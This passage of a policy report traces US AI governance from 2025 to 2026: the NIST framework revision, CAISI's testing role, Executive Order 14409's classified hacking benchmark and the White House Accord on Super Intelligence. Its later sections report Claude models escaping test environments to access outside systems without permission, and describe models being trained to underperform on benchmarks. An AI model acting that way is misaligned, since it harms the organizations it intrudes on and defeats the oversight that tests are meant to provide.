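In August, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still displayed the notice and still offered version 1.0 to users. NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, mentioned the White House's instruction directly above the original text, including the 2023 passages on inequitable outcomes and the environment. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page on the agency's resource site, also described the new version as in progress.

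Under NIST's rules, a minor revision of the framework would be version 1.1 and a major one would be version 2.0, so the number will show how large the agency considers the change. NIST had already planned to review the framework, with formal outside input, by 2028.

NIST promised in 2023 to update the framework through an "open, transparent process" in which all interested parties could take part. More than 240 organizations had contributed to version 1.0 over 18 months. The White House has already decided part of the next version's content, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Public comments could still influence whether NIST removes only a few phrases or whole subjects.

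### State laws that refer to NIST

A revision could change what companies must do to defend themselves under state law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits several uses of AI, including deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

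Because the Texas law names the profile, an edit to the AI RMF alone would not change this defense much. If NIST rewrote the profile too, the new text would apply without a vote in the Texas legislature. Companies could still follow the old advice on bias, but to use the defense they would also need to show that they complied with the new version or another recognized framework.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was more exposed to changes in the framework. It offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the latest version of the AI RMF, an international standard or an equivalent framework. If NIST had removed its advice on bias, a company could have based its defense on a framework that no longer dealt with algorithmic discrimination, the harm the act was mainly meant to prevent. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a replacement, Colorado's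 legislators postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026.

The Action Plan also recommended that the federal government withhold AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws". Goodwin wondered how the administration would judge the Texas law by that standard.

### Reactions to the plan

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) disputed the plan's premise, arguing that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with the European Union. That was fair of federal policy in July 2025, because Trump had already ended the reporting requirement for developers and the AI RMF was voluntary.

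Civil-rights and ethics groups objected to what the White House wanted to remove and to how much it favored industry. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, joined labor, civil-rights and environmental groups in a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They accused the White House of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules.

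Defenders of the plan also claimed to be protecting people from manipulation. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a release from the White House (2025) that the country had to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Jain also invoked Orwell, but he worried about officials who decide which models are neutral, whereas Sacks worried about developers who build their politics into a model. Jain's worry applies more to the order on federal purchasing, which lets the government cancel a contract, than to the edit of the voluntary NIST framework.

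R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the AI Action Plan as important and noted that the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments before writing it. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main drafter was Dean Ball, then a White House adviser on AI. The plan treats several dangers of advanced AI as serious, which is some evidence that the administration had not simply given up on safety.

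The White House recommended research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and on ways to keep AI systems under control. It wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, since a terrorist could use it to make a pathogen.

On the day the plan was released, Anthropic welcomed its support for safety research and testing. Anthropic also asked for a national requirement that frontier developers publish information about their safety practices, and it criticized the administration for allowing sales of some advanced chips to China.

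The instruction to NIST did not weaken the framework for safety researchers whose main concern is biological weapons or the loss of human control. It does not affect the AI RMF's advice that organizations should stop developing or deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. But the White House did target language close to the work of civil-rights groups concerned about discrimination, and it offered no replacement.

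Anthropic and civil-rights groups both complained about enforcement. Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to disclose their safety practices, and civil-rights groups wanted protections that people could enforce when an AI system harmed them, but the White House recommended neither.

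## 2026: voluntary testing of frontier models returns

While NIST was revising the AI RMF, the White House grew worried about what the newest frontier models could do to computer networks. Over the rest of 2026, it set up a federal testing arrangement and persuaded six companies to sign safety commitments. Both are voluntary, at least formally.

### What changed in the spring

At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, met with technology companies, cybersecurity companies and trade groups. They discussed security concerns about advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

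Trump's AI advisers had also changed. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation, left his post in late March, though he was still advising Trump in September. Tech Brew (2026) reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had filled his role and were reputed to be more hands-on. It added that much of what officials were now suggesting had been in the Biden rules that Trump revoked.

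On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" from the administration's earlier approach. That description fits the White House better than CAISI, which had been testing models by agreement all along. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements built on earlier ones and that CAISI would run its tests in classified settings.

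Commerce later took its announcement down. The page showed an error message and then redirected to CAISI's website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which cited a Reuters report. Removing the page did not by itself cancel the agreements.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in May but postponed the signing hours before the announcement. CyberScoop reported that a draft gave agencies 90 days to test new models. Some officials had compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve drugs before they are sold. Trump signed a revised version on June 2 that gives the government at most 30 days.

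### The consortium drops "safety" from its name

On May 29, between the postponed order and the signed one, NIST published a Federal Register notice (document 2026-10779) renaming the AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. By then the consortium had brought together more than 280 organizations. NIST said some of the old work would continue, but the group would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI.

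The consortium's work changed less than its name. Four of the six task groups deal with testing methods, draft standards, risk assessment and templates for documenting AI systems. NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

The remaining group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to look for solutions to several weaknesses of language models, including misinformation. Ten months earlier, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. The group's work doesn't conflict with that instruction, which covered only the framework, because the group serves intelligence analysts. But the two decisions suggest that the administration did not doubt that models produce misinformation, and objected to NIST advising companies about it.

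Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay in the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement allows them to make only a fixed public statement about the consortium, and they must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who exceed these limits.

### The June limits on CAISI

On June 9, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reining in CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the article as saying that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new order.

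Members of both parties objected to the pause. At the end of June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In a letter accompanying *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He cited research including CAISI's May 1 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He did not object to giving the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role, but wanted it to work with CAISI.

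CAISI also lost its director, Chris Fall, in July, three months after the administration chose him. CyberScoop cited Axios' sources as saying that he resigned, but *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) referred to reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Collin Burns, another leader of the unit. In the letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce to justify the departures, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. He thought CAISI's refusal to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content made the situation riskier.

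The pause later ended, at least for Chinese models. NIST lists subsequent assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 came out in August.

CAISI began publishing again but gained no more say in decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the unit had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. According to the article, CAISI was "only peripherally involved" when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The unit still tested models, but other officials decided what to do about them, which was an awkward result for safety researchers who had defended AISI in 2025 as the government's eyes and ears.

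### How the testing framework works

Trump ordered the 2026 testing framework in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

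The three agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the hacking abilities of AI models. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers of any "covered frontier model", meaning one that scores above a threshold on that benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

Suppose a company is finishing a model unusually good at finding flaws in water utilities' software. It can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose some of these partners together. A utility with early access could then find and repair flaws in its software before criminals get a similar tool.

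The order also required federal agencies to strengthen their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the country ahead in AI.

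The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether the agencies could do the work. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. This makes the choice to sideline CAISI harder to defend, since CAISI already had testers and working relationships with the labs.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It did not publish the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the text, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

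The White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to an overview the next day, according to a Wired report that Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes. Wired described the 30 days as the period before a model's public release, but the order counts them back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which date the framework uses without its text.

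The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, and they argued that open models were good for American innovation. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, while a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Defenders therefore need a head start on open models at least as much as on closed ones.

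Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. This means the government can't use that section as authority for such a requirement, but the clause doesn't limit its other powers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reads the clause too broadly, as forbidding an FDA for AI.

In June, the administration used such powers to force Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) called the move unprecedented. Officials did not finish the testing framework until August, so it cannot have been the basis for the directive. Still, a developer deciding whether to submit its next model knows that the government has already blocked a competitor's. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes &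 Gray, 2026) reasonably calls the order voluntary "in form".

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the framework. Hale (2026) reported the case on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Groups from the left and the right were also asking the White House to publish the text. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

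The government soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He learned little except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that people could disagree about AI risk but that handling it in secret was the "one clearly wrong way." She warned that secrecy makes corruption more likely, because only a few powerful officials and companies know the criteria, and that it hides avoidable mistakes.

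Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has a good case for classifying the benchmark. If the questions were public, a company could train its model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold, and hackers would learn which abilities the NSA takes most seriously. These reasons don't justify hiding the start date, the kinds of models covered or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A small company needs this information to decide whether to take part, and its larger competitors have already had a briefing.

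### The Accord and "super intelligence"

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. More came to light afterwards, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

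On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The text, which Trump posted on his social network, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of controls and audits:

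- controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

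Unlike Lutnick's June 2025 list of risks for CAISI, the Accord directly addresses models that evade human control. This is probably because three of the six companies had seen models do so, which made the danger "demonstrable," to use Lutnick's word.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has pressed for slower frontier development, called it only "a start". Amodei's description fits the text better, because much of the content was still missing. The companies promised to keep meeting to agree on standards, and the Accord allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

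The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the one for the standards, auditors may at first have to judge each company by its own rules.

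Also on September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to write the term into law. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, but the order applies the name to all AI. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November.

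NIST quickly adopted the term. In October, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, published guidance on how developers can prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating models. The new name begins "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards", and its last two letters evidently stand for super intelligence. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), "SI incidents" include cyberattacks on AI systems and ordinary malfunctions, though a reader who did not know about the order could easily think the agency was preparing for far more serious events.

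### Comparison with EO 14110

Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the testing framework was "more or less the exact same plan" as Biden's, only worse. The table compares both 2026 arrangements with the duties that EO 14110 placed on developers.

| | EO 14110 (2023) | 2026 testing framework | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Companies had to report training runs, security measures and safety test results | Companies may submit models | Companies promise controls and audits |
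| Scope | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and evasion of human control | Hacking abilities; reportedly no open models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and alignment |
| Publicity | Public thresholds, confidential reports | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | Public text; auditors report to company boards |
| Enforcement | Government could demand the reports by law but not stop a release | None in the order | None beyond the companies themselves |

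Masnick is right about the purpose, since Biden and Trump both wanted the government to learn about dangerous abilities before a model reached the public. But EO 14110 required companies to report information and did not give the government access to their models. The 2026 framework lets companies give the government access voluntarily and has no reporting requirement. A company that found its model could help hackers had to report that result to Commerce in 2024, but does not have to under the 2026 framework. The framework is much closer to the voluntary agreements that AISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

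The testing framework is also narrower. It covers hacking, and the Accord adds biological and chemical risks and alignment. Neither covers discrimination, which EO 14110 told federal agencies to address.

Masnick's claim that the new plan is worse is strongest on whether the rules are public. A start-up could check its plans against a public threshold under Biden, but has to ask the government under Trump. Masnick pointed out that some venture capitalists had backed Trump in the name of "little tech", and small companies know the least about the new framework.

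EO 14409 requires less of companies than EO 14110 did, yet the Trump administration made Anthropic disable a model, which nothing in EO 14110 would have allowed Biden to do. A developer now has fewer written federal duties but a greater risk of sudden intervention for reasons it cannot look up in advance. Binding written duties for frontier developers come from the states, and the law firm Pillsbury noted when Trump signed the June order that California and New York had both enacted them.
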